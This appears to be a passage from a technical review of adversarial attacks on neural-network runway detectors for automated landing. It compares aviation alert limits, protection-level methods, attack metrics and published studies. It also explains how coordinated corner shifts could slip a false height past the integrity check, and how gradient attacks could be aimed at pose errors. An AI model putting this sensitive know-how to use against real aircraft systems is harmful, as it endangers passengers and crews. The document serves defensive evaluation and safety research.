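The limit keeps tightening during the final approach. ICAO's standard for the microwave landing system (MLS), an alternative to the ILS, allows the slowly varying part of the vertical guidance error to reach 0.2 degrees, or about 130 m, at 37 km from the threshold. At the threshold, it allows no more than 0.6 m. Interpolating between these values gives about 7 m at 3 km and 2.4 m at decision height. The system must meet these accuracy limits 95 per cent of the time, so they are stricter than alert limits.

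The aircraft's size explains some of this tightening. The MLS standard puts the guidance path 15 m above the threshold and assumes the wheels may hang up to 5.8 m below the receiving antenna's path. That leaves 9.2 m under the wheels, so an aircraft 10 m too low would touch the ground before reaching the runway.

Cameras partly compensate because one pixel of error corresponds to a smaller height error as the runway gets closer. The MLS limits, converted to pixels, therefore grow from 1.7 pixels at 6 km to 4.7 at decision height. As the aircraft approaches, an attacker has to move the runway corners further in the image to exceed these limits, but an error that exceeds them late leaves little time to recover.

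### Height matters more than distance

On a stabilised approach, the aircraft descends along a fixed slope, and vertical guidance depends on how far the aircraft is above or below it. For a 3° slope, if the estimated height is right but the estimated range is wrong by ΔZ, the software places the slope too high or too low by ΔZ × tan 3°, about a nineteenth of the range error. A range error of 286 m therefore has the same effect on vertical guidance as a height error of 15 m.

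The touchdown limits have a similar imbalance: the permitted zone is 763 m long, but the outboard gear must stay within a width of 42 m. For an aircraft aiming 305 m past the threshold, the zone begins 245 m before the aiming point. Ignoring the flare (the final raising of the nose that slows the descent), a path 13 m too low would meet the ground there.

Errors in camera-based position estimates usually combine range and height. In the previous section's example, a one-pixel error put the range 94 m out but made the aircraft seem only about 3 m above the path. If a study reported this as a position error of 94 m, it would be more than twice the 40 m limit, even though it had little effect on guidance. The median error of 201 m that Theau and Ducoffe measured without an attack also combines all three directions, so it does not show how far the aircraft would have strayed from the path.

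Range errors still matter if the software uses distance to decide when to begin the flare, or to check that enough runway remains. The effect of an error also depends on its sign and how long it lasts. If the estimated height is too great, the aircraft flies low and risks landing short, whereas an estimate that is too low leads to a long landing. The navigation filter may remove a jump in one frame, but a smaller error that lasts 20 seconds will steer the aircraft. So there is no single error in metres above which an attack becomes dangerous.

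### Protection levels for a camera

During a real approach the true position error is unknown, so the software computes a protection level, which is a bound that the error exceeds only with a stated small probability. If the protection level is below the alert limit, the system may be used. Otherwise the system signals that it is unavailable, and the crew relies on other instruments.

Satellite receivers have done this for decades. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, which Bruvik and colleagues published in August 2026, adapts the calculation to PnP. Their method assumes that each predicted corner normally has a Gaussian error whose size the network estimates correctly. Any other error, such as a misidentified corner, counts as a fault and may displace the corner in any direction by any amount. The simulation covers one faulty corner at a time and relies on the assumption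 from the previous section that corners fail independently.

For each corner, the software looks for the displacement that changes the estimated pose most while producing the least mismatch in the residual test. The ratio of pose error to mismatch is called the slope, g. It then calculates λ, the largest mismatch that the test could still miss with a tolerable probability. Their product is the worst pose error that an undetected fault is likely to cause. The final bound takes the worst corner and adds a margin for ordinary noise:

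PL = (largest g) × λ + k × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the estimated position along one axis, and k depends on how much risk the designer accepts. With the paper's settings, λ is about 7 and k about 4.6 (calculated).

Bruvik and colleagues tested the formula on simulated corner positions, without images or a neural network. They assumed a camera with an image 4,000 pixels wide and a field of view of about 30 degrees. At a distance of 2 km, the vertical bound was 6 m with the orientation known, which would satisfy even ICAO's 10 m limit. With the orientation unknown, the bound was at least 24 m, so the system would have been unavailable under that limit.

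The bound on error along the track was just under 140 m, even with the orientation known. Whether this matters depends on how a regulator reads "horizontal". The FAA defines the horizontal protection level as describing a region around the position, which includes errors along the track. On that reading, the camera would fail the 40 m limit by a wide margin, although it would easily pass a limit on lateral error alone.

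More keypoints reduce the error bounds considerably. At 1 km, with the orientation unknown, the bound along the track fell from over 400 m with four keypoints to about 32 m with 20. The bounds also grow in proportion to the pixel noise, so they are larger for a coarser camera. In the previous section's example, each pixel covers about 3.5 times the angle, which would increase the vertical bound from 6 m to about 21 m, above the 10 m limit.

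The paper's risk budget allows a probability of 1 in 100,000 that the error exceeds the bound undetected, which is 50 times ICAO's figure for a whole Category I approach. Using ICAO's figure instead raises the bounds by a little under a fifth. The fault rate of 1 in 10,000 per corner is less certain because it has not been measured. Bruvik and colleagues say that operational use would require a proven limit on the detector's fault rate and a check of its uncertainty estimates.

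### When several corners move together

The bound does not hold against an attacker who can move all the corners, because PnP fits any shift that matches a real camera movement. Bruvik and colleagues acknowledge that the protection level would be infinite without some restriction on the possible faults.

Suppose the paper's simulated camera is on an aircraft 2 km away whose orientation is known. If the aircraft's height changed by 10 m, the two near corners would move about 37 pixels vertically and the two far corners about 15. An attack that moved the predicted corners by those amounts would produce a height error of 10 m, well above the 6 m bound, without adding any mismatch. The software would still report the height as accurate to within 6 m.

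If the orientation is unknown, an attacker could produce the same height error by moving only the far edge, by about 22 pixels, because PnP would absorb the rest as pitch. But the system would already be unavailable under a 10 m alert limit, since its bound is at least 24 m. A known orientation makes the attack harder, because all four corners have to move in the right proportion, but it also makes a successful attack more serious, because the system is more likely to be in use. These calculations don't show whether anyone can make a real runway detector move its corners so precisely.

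The guarantee is weaker against an attacker, even when only one corner is faulty. The paper's settings allow the residual test to miss a borderline fault 1.25 per cent of the time. That is acceptable for accidental faults, because some corner fails in only about 4 images in 10,000, so the probability that a fault occurs and the test misses it is 5 in a million. When an attacker causes the fault, its probability becomes 1, and the chance of missing a borderline fault rises to about 1 in 80 for each attacked image.

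Ordinary failures might also break the assumption of independence. Bruvik and colleagues mention a misidentified runway edge as a possible fault, which could move both corners of the edge at once. If each of the four edges failed this way once in 10,000 images, two-corner faults would occur 40 times as often as the paper's entire risk budget allows. With five or more keypoints, the method can cover two simultaneous faults even when the orientation is unknown, but if the extra points lie along the same edge, one repainted line might shift them all.

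Satellite receivers have the same weakness, because false signals that agree with one another also pass the residual test. An independent sensor offers better protection in both cases. A radio or barometric altimeter could reveal a false height that the camera's geometry cannot, much as ICAO's 35 m limit depends on a separate barometric altimeter.

### Do these limits suit a camera?

These alert limits may all be unsuitable for runway detectors, because ICAO's table covers satellite signals received by a fault-free receiver. A camera's errors change with distance and are much larger along the track than across it. They also depend on what the runway looks like, so a network could fail on every approach to one airport and never at another, a pattern that an average failure rate would hide.

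ICAO's reasoning partly supports the objection. ICAO permits a range of vertical limits because satellite monitors behave differently from ILS monitors, and it expects a justification for each system's limit above 10 m. A camera system's limits could be justified in the same way, perhaps with a loose limit along the track and tight lateral and vertical limits that change with distance.

Obstacles and runway edges are in the same place whatever sensor the aircraft uses. EASA's touchdown limits are therefore the firmest yardstick, because they specify where the wheels may land regardless of how the aircraft found the runway. For an attack earlier in the approach, ICAO's bands of 4, 10 and 15 m are a sensible guide to height errors near 200 feet, although they were set on the assumption that a pilot takes over visually.

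Regulators have so far dealt with cameras mainly as an aid to pilots. EASA's 2022 rule update covers enhanced, synthetic and combined vision systems and automatic landing, according to a notice republished by Polit-X. The notice lists no category for neural networks that calculate position. EASA's November 2025 proposal on trustworthy AI concerns AI assurance more generally.

The European standards body EUROCAE sets minimum performance for the landing system as a whole in its *Minimum Aviation Systems Performance Standard for RPAS Automatic Take-off and Landing* (2021), which covers fixed-wing drones that land without visual help from their remote pilot. Setting limits specifically for a runway detector would require much better data on how these neural networks fail. This is one reason Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PASS*, built a simulator that can reproduce visual errors too dangerous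 to test in flight.

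## What an attack success rate says about a landing

Aviation authorities set their limits in metres, but most attack studies report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked cases that meet the study's own criterion of failure. An ASR of 80 per cent might mean that the detector missed the runway in four of five images, or that it drew a displaced box in those images while the aircraft's estimated position barely changed.

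### What researchers measure

Most of these measures come from general object detection, and only the last is in metres.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Missed-detection rate | Share of real runways that the detector fails to find |
| False-detection rate | Share of detections that do not match a real runway |
| Loss of average precision | Fall in a score that combines missed runways and false alarms |
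| Overlap below a threshold | Share of images in which the predicted box overlaps the true one by less than a set amount, often 0.5 |
| Keypoint error | Distance in pixels between the predicted and true corners |
| Position error above a threshold | Share of images in which the position from PnP is wrong by more than a set number of metres |

Different studies use the same names for different quantities. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides false detections by the number of cases where there was nothing to find. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) divides them by the total number of predictions. Mean average precision (mAP) can be averaged over several overlap thresholds or calculated at a single threshold of 0.5. The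 YOLOv8 detector tested on LARD 2.0 scores 0.70 by the first definition and 0.97 by the second.

Studies define attack success rate (ASR) differently. In the examples that Winter and colleagues collected, one attack counted as successful if the detector gave the attacker's chosen label to a box that overlapped the object by more than 0.3. Another study required a correct detection to have an overlap above 0.5 and a minimum confidence that differed between detectors. Nguyen and colleagues cite an attack that counted as successful only if every box in the image disappeared.

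For runways, Theau and Ducoffe report a survival rate, the share of images in which the three-dimensional position error stays within 1,000 m. The threshold is in metres, but it is very loose. In the earlier worked example, with the aircraft 3 km from the runway, the detector would have to make the near edge 8 pixels too narrow, a quarter of its width, to place the aircraft 1,000 m too far away.

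### One set of outputs, several success rates

Suppose a study attacks 100 images taken from that same position with the 2,448-pixel camera, and a PnP solver estimates both position and orientation. The number of images in each row below is invented, but the errors are calculated from the geometry, assuming the box follows the corners.

| Detector's output | Images | Box overlap | Average corner error | Position error |
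|---|---|---|---|---|
| No runway | 10 | None | None | No position |
| All corners 12 pixels to one side | 30 | 0.45 | 12 pixels | Almost none |
| Far edge 10 pixels to one side | 15 | 0.94 | 5 pixels | 28 m laterally |
| Near edge 3 pixels too narrow | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 pixels | About 290 m, mostly along track |
| Correct corners | 25 | 1 | 0 | None |

If a missing runway counts as a failure under every criterion, the same 100 outputs give these rates:

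| Criterion | ASR |
|---|---|
| No runway returned | 10% |
| Box overlap below 0.5 | 40% |
| Average corner error above 3 pixels | 55% |
| Position error above 1,000 m | 10% |
| Position error above 100 m | 30% |
| Lateral error above 16 m | 25% |

The overlap criterion includes the 30 images in which PnP turns the shift into a small yaw error and the position hardly changes. It excludes all 15 images with a lateral error of 28 m, which would put an aircraft off the side of a 45 m wide runway if the error lasted until touchdown. If the study left out missing runways, the rate for errors above 1,000 m would fall from 10 per cent to zero.

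### From a wrong output to an unsafe landing

Missed runways and rejected corners usually affect only continuity, while a false position that the software accepts threatens integrity. An attack that hides the runway in 90 per cent of images may therefore be less dangerous than one that produces a believable false position in 5 per cent.

A false detection may have no effect unless it outranks the real runway, and the false-detection rate doesn't measure how often that happens.

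Research on self-driving cars has the same problem. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reviewed physical attacks that hide objects such as stop signs from a car's detector. All the studies it covered measured success by the share of frames in which the detector missed the object, and none tested the effect on the whole driving system. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) uses a stricter definition, under which an attack succeeds only if the wrong predictions affect later components and eventually cause the system to fail.

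### Frames and approaches

A per-frame success rate of 10 per cent could come from three different attacks. One might work on scattered single frames, which a navigation filter could largely smooth out. Another might work on every frame of one approach in ten. A third might fail until the last 600 m of a 6,000 m approach and then work on every frame, giving every landing false guidance for its final 9 seconds.

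An attack's success rate per approach depends on how many frames must fail. At 10 frames per second, a 6,000 m approach takes about 860 frames. If frames fail independently and one failure is enough, an attack with a per-frame success rate of 0.5 per cent succeeds on 99 per cent of approaches. If the attack needs ten failures in a row, even a per-frame rate of 50 per cent gives success on only about a third of approaches. Frames in a real approach are not independent, so neither calculation replaces a test on complete sequences. LARD's still images come from many runways and distances, so a success rate across them is not the share of frames that would fail in any one approach.

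*ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) defines attack success differently for single predictions and whole drives. Its attacks corrupted the text instructions given to Alpamayo, a family of driving models from NVIDIA, and left the camera images unchanged. For single predictions, the attack succeeded if any of several corrupted instructions made the planned path sufficiently worse. In closed-loop simulation, where the model's output steered the car, the attack had to increase the deviation that occurred without an attack by more than a threshold, on average, over a minimum number of consecutive steps.

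The attack on the first Alpamayo model had a success rate of 33.6 per cent on single predictions and 72.0 per cent in closed-loop simulation. The two tests used different criteria and driving scenes, so the attack was not necessarily twice as effective in simulation. But small deviations can build up when each output changes the next input, so a low success rate on single frames does not prove that a system is safe.

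Small samples also make the measured success rate uncertain. If an attack fails on all 100 test images, its true success rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. By comparison, ICAO's integrity requirement for a Category I approach allows a risk of 2 in 10 million.

### Scatter and bias

Suppose an attack adds an independent random error to the position estimate in each frame, with a standard deviation of 30 m. Averaging over 10 frames reduces the standard deviation to 30/√10, or about 9.5 m. If the attack instead shifts every estimate by 30 m in the same direction, the average is still wrong by 30 m.

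Most real errors probably lie somewhere in between. If the correlation between any two frames is ρ, the standard deviation after averaging n frames is

σ √((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n).

With σ = 30 m, n = 10 and ρ = 0.5, this gives 22 m. A filter designed for independent frames would still calculate 9.5 m and give the camera too much weight.

The more harmful attack can have the lower success rate. If a study counts any frame with an error above 15 m as a success, Gaussian scatter with a standard deviation of 30 m succeeds in about 62 per cent of frames, while a constant shift of 12 m never does. But averaging over 100 frames reduces the scatter to about 3 m and leaves the shift at 12 m. The scatter is also easier to notice, because an aircraft can't jump 30 m between frames.

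The direction of a constant error also matters. A 30 m shift along the track moves the calculated 3-degree path up or down by only 1.6 m, but the same shift sideways is more than half the width of a 45 m runway.

### Comparing published attacks

Winter and colleagues ran four published attacks under the same conditions, on seven detectors and a standard set of everyday photographs. All the attacks were digital, and none involved runways. One score measured how well a detector located objects, regardless of how it labelled them. Another measured the share of objects that the detector both found and labelled correctly.

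EBAD, an attack that aims to change labels, reduced YOLOv3's location score by 19.5 per cent, its labelling score by 51.0 per cent and its mAP by 74.5 per cent. A paper could report any of these figures as the attack's effect. For a runway detector with only one label, the drop in location score is probably the most relevant.

Perturbation budgets are just as inconsistent. ε usually means the largest change allowed to any pixel value on the 255-step scale. In EBAD it limits the total change, but in CAA it limits only the change at each step. A third attack, OSFD, changed pixel values by up to 7 with ε set to 5. OSFD's largest pixel change was the smallest in the benchmark, but on a scale designed to match human perception, its images differed from the originals almost twice as much as EBAD's did at ε = 10.

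Success also depended on details that a headline rate leaves out:

- TOG, an older attack, reduced YOLOv3's mAP from 79 to 2 per cent on its developers' version of the network, but only from 76 to 59 per cent on another version.
- AFOG, a recent attack, left a detector called DETR with an mAP of 13 per cent. Resizing the attacked images to their original dimensions raised it to 67 per cent. Runway systems often crop or resize images, so this could matter a great deal.
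- Images that OSFD created using YOLOv3 reduced YOLOv3's mAP by 91 per cent and that of DINO, a newer detector, by 27 per cent.

Calculation time is another obstacle to using these attacks in flight. OSFD needed an average of 44 seconds per image on the benchmark's hardware, during which an airliner on approach flies about 3 km. An attacker could avoid the delay by preparing one perturbation for all images, as in the fourth attack, Phantom Sponges. Phantom Sponges reduced YOLOv3's mAP by only 16 per cent, but it was designed to add false objects while keeping the real detections.

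Winter and colleagues excluded physical attacks because researchers can't reproduce printing, lighting and camera angles consistently. They also excluded patches, which are measured by size and shape rather than by small pixel changes. Their benchmark therefore has no common scale for comparing the patches and altered markings that an attacker might place near a runway.

### When accuracy ranks the wrong network first

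In road driving, which network looked safest has depended on the metric. Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, attacked four lane-detection networks with simulated road patches in 100 one-second driving scenes. The usual accuracy score is the share of points on a lane line that the network places within 20 pixels of their true position. Sato and Chen also simulated a car steering by each network's output and measured how far it strayed from the lane centre.

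| Network | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Deviation, clean | Deviation, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.21 m | 0.48 m |
| UltraFast | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.18 m | 0.58 m |
| PolyLaneNet | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.20 m | 0.38 m |
| LaneATT | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.21 m | 0.72 m |

SCNN had the best accuracy under attack, but PolyLaneNet kept the car closest to the lane centre. One reason is that the accuracy score weights all points equally, although errors near the car affect steering more than distant ones.

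Sato and Chen also argue that higher accuracy on clean images may have made driving worse, because accuracy and deviation had correlations of −0.57 to −0.65. That reading is doubtful, since a smaller deviation is better and a useful accuracy score should therefore correlate negatively with it. Their results under attack, where the correlations were only between −0.27 and 0.08, are stronger evidence against the score.

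The misranking also depended on training. After the researchers trained the networks further on footage from the test dataset, SCNN had both the highest accuracy under attack and the smallest deviation, 0.52 m compared with 0.54 m for PolyLaneNet.

Converting the lane errors to distances on the ground helped only a little, with an average correlation of 0.29 under attack. A single-frame measure that included a steering simulation correlated far better, at 0.93 to 0.97. The equivalent for a runway detector would be to feed the position estimated from one attacked image into the guidance software and calculate how far the aircraft would deviate from its path.

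### What a study has to report

A study has to report position errors in metres, separately along the track, sideways and vertically, for comparison with an alert limit. *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (Li, Angelov and colleagues, 2024) averages errors in distance, path angles and orientation into one percentage, which can't be converted back into metres.

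The study should also state how far from the runway threshold each error occurs, how long it lasts and whether it keeps the same direction. With a time to alert of 6 seconds, a system running at 10 frames per second processes 60 frames before a warning is overdue, so results from isolated images can't show whether an error would persist in the same direction over that time.

For each image or approach, the study also has to subtract the error the detector makes without an attack, as Teymoorianfard and colleagues do for driving. On Theau and Ducoffe's clean images, an error threshold of 100 m would give a "success rate" of more than 50 per cent without any attack.

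Finally, the study has to state whether the attacker had access to the network's internals, how many queries they made, and whether they could adapt the attack to each image. A low success rate may only mean that the search was poor. In Theau and Ducoffe's tests of camera roll and contrast, a gradient-based white-box search often found less damaging changes than random sampling.

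## Digital perturbations of runway images

Two studies have searched for image changes that make a runway network fail and then measured the error in pose. Li and colleagues at Lancaster University altered pixels, while Theau and Ducoffe at Airbus altered the camera's roll and the image's contrast. Both groups used stored LARD or LARD 2.0 images and methods that other researchers had developed for ordinary image recognition.

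### Gradient attacks

Most white-box attacks use the gradient, which lists how much the network's error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses it once. In the notation of *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), the attacked image is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where x is the original image, θ the network's weights and y the correct answer. J is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is, and ∇ₓJ is its gradient. The formula keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel changes by ε, up or down. For the toy detector described earlier, the gradient consists of the weights themselves, and changing each pixel by one brightness step was an FGSM attack with ε = 1/255.

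A real network's gradient changes as the image changes, so one large step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xᵗ, y))).

Here α is the step size. The projection Π pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value or left the valid brightness range. *Off the Rails* (2026), a study of driving planners, set ε to 8/255 and α to 2/255 and ran 20 steps. Four steps are enough for a pixel to reach the limit, and the remaining 16 allow pixels to reverse direction.

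A test that uses only FGSM can make a fragile network look robust. On simulated driving videos, the attack in *UniAda* (2026) caused an average steering error of 29.2 degrees in one network, while FGSM caused about 1 degree. In tests of driving planners in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026), PGD often increased the error at the end of the planned path by more than 5 m, while FGSM had a much smaller effect. That study appears to have altered the planner's data about surrounding traffic rather than camera pixels.

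### Choosing what to attack

J can be any measure of error with a usable gradient. For a runway detector, the choice of J largely determines the kind of position error the perturbation causes.

To hide the runway, the search lowers the detector's confidence below the cut-off, which Theau and Ducoffe set at 0.25. Lowering one candidate's score may not be enough, because the detector then uses the next-best candidate.

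The search displaces the bounding box by reducing its overlap with the true box. *RESBev* (2026), which attacked networks that produce overhead maps of a car's surroundings, combined an overlap term with the usual classification loss. Its PGD attack also included a term that encouraged false detections. The largest changes in those tests were between 1 and 4 brightness steps.

An attack on keypoints could maximize the total distance between the predicted and true corners, but the search might then move all four corners the same way, which PnP turns into a small yaw error with almost no change in position. *Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving* (2019) applied a more useful measure to a driving network, the size of the FGSM step needed to move a correct prediction by 80 pixels. For a runway, the safety limits could set this distance. In the earlier worked example,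 an error of 3.5 pixels in the runway's apparent length, seen from 3,000 m, corresponds to a height error of 10 m. A tester could report the smallest ε that causes that error.

Some systems instead use semantic segmentation, labelling every pixel as runway or background, and derive the corners from the labelled area. *TsallisPGD* (2026) explains that PGD with the standard training loss works poorly against such networks on general imagery, because it often fails to change pixels the network labels confidently and focuses too much on uncertain ones. On a runway, the uncertain pixels are probably along the edges. An attack that changed only those would barely affect the share of correctly labelled pixels but could still move the estimated corners.

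The search can also target the final position. If E is the distance between the estimated position p and the true one, and k stands for the predicted corners, the chain rule gives

∂E/∂x = ∂E/∂p · ∂p/∂k · ∂k/∂x.

The middle factor describes how PnP converts corner errors into position errors. It is far larger for range than for height or lateral offset, so a search that maximises E will tend to find range errors, which usually matter least for guidance. The search could produce a large error in metres without showing how far the same pixel budget could push the aircraft sideways.

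### Access to the pixels

Altering pixels in flight would require control of the camera, its data link or the detector's computer. Someone with that much control would have simpler options, such as replacing the whole image or overwriting the corner coordinates after the network produces them. The main advantage of a subtle perturbation is that a pilot or investigator looking at the image would see nothing wrong. Digital perturbation is still an unlikely first choice for attacking an aircraft, although a compromised camera or maintenance computer would be a serious security failure.

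An attack might be easier before the aircraft flies. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, sort attacks by whether they affect the data, the training or the system in operation. Li and colleagues worry mainly about the data. They use federated learning, in which several organisations train on their own images and share only the network updates. An outsider who slipped altered images into one organisation's collection could therefore affect everyone's detector. *An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing* (2025) concerns a related threat to drones, in which an attacker plants a hidden behaviour in the network in advance.

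### Why researchers still run digital tests

Digital tests are cheap and exactly repeatable. A researcher can apply the same change to thousands of approaches and measure the result against the known runway corners. Doing this with painted surfaces and real flights would be very expensive. A failure under a tiny perturbation also shows that the network relies on image details unrelated to the runway's position.

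The tests also cover some physical changes, because these reach the network as changes in pixel values. If no change of up to ε per pixel could move the corners, then haze or glare within that limit couldn't either. The tests don't cover patches or repainted markings, which alter a small area by far more than 8 brightness steps, so a network that resists small changes across the whole image may still fail against them.

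The results of digital attacks also depend on how the software prepares the image. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) describes a taxiing network that averaged its camera image down to 8 by 16 pixels and held the average brightness constant, which left an attacker few values to alter. A landing detector can't shrink its image that much. At that resolution, the near edge of the runway in the worked example, 3,000 m away, would be about a fifth of a pixel wide.

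The problem remains even when the image is tiny. *SAVER* (2024) added random noise to each pixel of the reduced image for the same taxiing task, with the simulated aircraft starting 5 m off the centreline. The analysis could not show a 90 per cent likelihood that the aircraft would be within 1 m of the centreline after 100 m of taxiing. Because the noise was not designed to cause harm, this result concerns sensitivity rather than attack.

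### Seven attacks on LARD

Li and colleagues started with a large network that they had trained on 35,000 images of road lanes, reasoning that lanes and runways have similar features. They then divided 14,000 LARD images equally among five simulated organisations and used adversarial training, in which a network learns from pairs of clean and attacked images to give the right answer despite a perturbation.

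The test set had 2,221 synthetic images of 79 runways and 103 hand-labelled frames from real landing footage of 38 runways. The researchers attacked every image with each of seven algorithms: FGSM, PGD, BIM (a close relative of PGD), Carlini and Wagner's attack, DeepFool, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, and SSAH, which alters fine image detail. This gave 15,547 attacked synthetic images and 721 attacked real ones.

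Their score is the average error over six outputs: distance along the track, vertical path angle, lateral path angle, yaw, pitch and roll.

| Version of the network | Test images | Error, synthetic | Error, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Clean | 19.5% | 26.3% |
| Complete | Attacked | 21.4% | 29.0% |
| Without adversarial training | Attacked | 43.9% | 48.5% |
| Without adversarial training, federated learning or the limited fine-tuning method | Attacked | 52.5% | 59.1% |

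The attacks raised the complete network's error by 1.9 percentage points on synthetic images and 2.7 on real ones. Switching from clean synthetic images to clean real ones raised it more, by 6.8 points.

Adversarial training roughly halved the error under attack on synthetic images. Li and colleagues don't report the error on unattacked images for the network trained without it, so some of that network's 43.9 per cent error under attack may have been there before the attack.

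The main reason for caution is that the same algorithms generated the attacks for training and testing, so a kind of attack the network wasn't trained on might work much better. The paper also doesn't report ε or the number of steps, so readers can't tell how strong the attacks were. DeepFool and the saliency map attack were designed to change a classifier's label, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers adapted them to a network that outputs distances and angles.

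The 721 attacked real images are seven versions of each of 103 frames, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests. A difference of 2.7 points could depend heavily on a few runways.

The averaging also hides the position error. Suppose each percentage is relative to the true value, which the paper does not specify. An average error of 21.4 per cent could mean that all six outputs are wrong by that proportion, so the distance estimate for an aircraft 3,000 m away would be off by about 640 m. It could also mean that yaw is wrong by 128 per cent and the other five outputs, including position, are exactly right. Roll and yaw are also often close to zero, where even a small error gives a large percentage. The study is evidence that adversarial training can help a network that estimates pose from runway images, but it doesn't show whether any attacked approach would have stayed within an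 alert limit.

### Worst-case roll and contrast

Theau and Ducoffe used YOLOv8-Pose and PnP to measure position in metres, and searched for the camera roll, or the combination of roll and contrast, that produced the largest error.

Rolling the camera about its viewing axis leaves its position unchanged, so a perfect detector would give the same position at every roll angle. The researchers tested roll limits from 2 to 30 degrees in either direction. They describe up to 5 degrees as ordinary crosswind and light turbulence, 10 to 15 as heavy turbulence or a tight manoeuvre, and 20 to 30 as extreme. Contrast ranged from 0.9 to 1.1 times its original value in the mildest test and from 0.4 to 2.5 times in the harshest.

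They compared three search methods, APGD, random sampling and GeoRobust, on 100 randomly chosen images. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. GeoRobust divides the range of possible settings into boxes, tests them and keeps subdividing those that could still contain the worst case. It needs no gradient and works with any PnP software.

APGD needs a gradient through the whole calculation, which standard PnP software doesn't provide. The researchers therefore replaced it with a differentiable version called BPnP during the gradient search and compared the two on 1,000 clean images:

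| Source of corners | Median error, standard PnP | Median error, BPnP |
|---|---|---|
| True corners | 69.6 m (2.2% of range) | 69.9 m (2.2%) |
| YOLOv8-Pose predictions | 201.3 m (5.9%) | 238.0 m (6.8%) |

GeoRobust found the most failures at every roll limit. APGD did no better than random sampling when only roll varied, and worse than random sampling when contrast varied too. With roll limited to 10 degrees and contrast to between 0.7 and 1.4, the median error APGD found levelled off at about 500 m, while the median error GeoRobust found passed 1,000 m within two seconds of computing per image. In the harshest test, GeoRobust reduced the survival rate at the 1,000 m threshold almost to zero.

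Theau and Ducoffe blame the error's many small peaks and dips, which trap a search that only moves uphill. They argue that the close match between the two PnP versions rules out the solver as the cause. This argument is only partly convincing, because similar positions don't guarantee useful gradients, and BPnP produced some very large errors when the predicted corners were poor.

The result is also weak evidence about pixel attacks. Random sampling can quickly cover the possibilities when only one or two settings vary, but it has almost no chance of finding the right combination of changes to millions of pixels, as the toy detector showed. Gradient search can therefore be poor at finding the worst roll angle and still be very good at finding harmful pixel changes.

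Whether detection failed depended on distance as well as roll. Below about 2,600 m, GeoRobust made 90 per cent of images fail with a roll limit of around 15 degrees. Farther out, it needed about 30 degrees. APGD mostly did not reach that failure rate even at 45 degrees, so a tester who relied on it would have greatly overestimated the safe range.

The detector surprisingly failed more easily at close range, where a one-pixel corner error causes a smaller position error. If range came from width alone, a 1,000 m error at 2,000 m would require the near edge to look a third narrower than it is, so small corner shifts are an unlikely cause. The detector may have lost the runway, which the study scores as a 5,000 m error, or badly misplaced its corners. The survival rate doesn't distinguish between these cases.

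The software also filled the blank areas of each rotated image with mirrored scenery, which a real camera would never see. The mirrored scenery may have contributed to some failures.

A threshold of 1,000 m is 25 times ICAO's 40 m horizontal alert limit and almost 29 times its loosest vertical limit for a Category I approach. An image with an error of 900 m could still count as a survivor. A 40 m threshold would have been useless here, however, because more than half the images exceeded it even when the true corners were used. The baseline must be much more accurate before this test can show whether a disturbance pushes the position error past the alert limits.

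Theau and Ducoffe searched for the worst flight conditions and did not model an attacker who chooses the pixels. Their results apply to a banking aircraft or a change in the light. They also traced the error through to the estimated position, which sets a useful standard for attack studies.

### Proofs about small pixel changes

Formal verification means trying to prove that no change within a given limit can cause a failure, so it does not depend on the quality of a search.

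In *Verification for Object Detection*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) tested whether predicted runway bounding boxes remain stable when an image is altered. They used 40 synthetic LARD images of Reykjavík's domestic airport, taken between about 600 m and 2 km from the runway and reduced to 256 by 256 pixels. For each image, their software calculated the full range of positions that each side of the box could reach under a given change, then the smallest possible overlap with the true box. They counted the box as stable if this overlap was at least 0.5.

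| Change to the image | Share of boxes proven stable at increasing strengths |
|---|---|
| Each pixel changes independently | 97.2% at 0.0004, 75.0% at 0.0006, 27.8% at 0.0008 |
| All pixels brighten or darken together | 94.4% at 0.004, 86.1% at 0.006, 66.7% at 0.008 |

The first row covers every perturbation that FGSM or PGD could produce within the same limit. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common, 0.0008 is a fifth of one brightness step, and the attacks in *Off the Rails* used a limit about 40 times as large. At 0.001, a quarter of a step, the method could not prove anything about any of the boxes.

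A box not proven stable may still be stable, because the calculation overestimates the range of outputs the network can produce. On the same network and images, a cruder way of bounding the overlap reduced the share proven stable at 0.0004 from 97.2 to 25.0 per cent. The network was small and built for the experiment, and Cohen and colleagues had not yet extended the method to detectors such as YOLO.

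Corners seem harder to protect than boxes. Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation*, verified segmentation networks that estimate an aircraft's pose during landing. Cohen and colleagues compared these results with those for boxes. Every box was provably stable up to a pixel change of 0.0002, but the corner stage only up to 0.00000001. The networks were different, so the ratio of 20,000 is only a rough comparison. Still, it means that a strong guarantee for the first stage of a landing system provides almost no assurance about the position the last stage produces.

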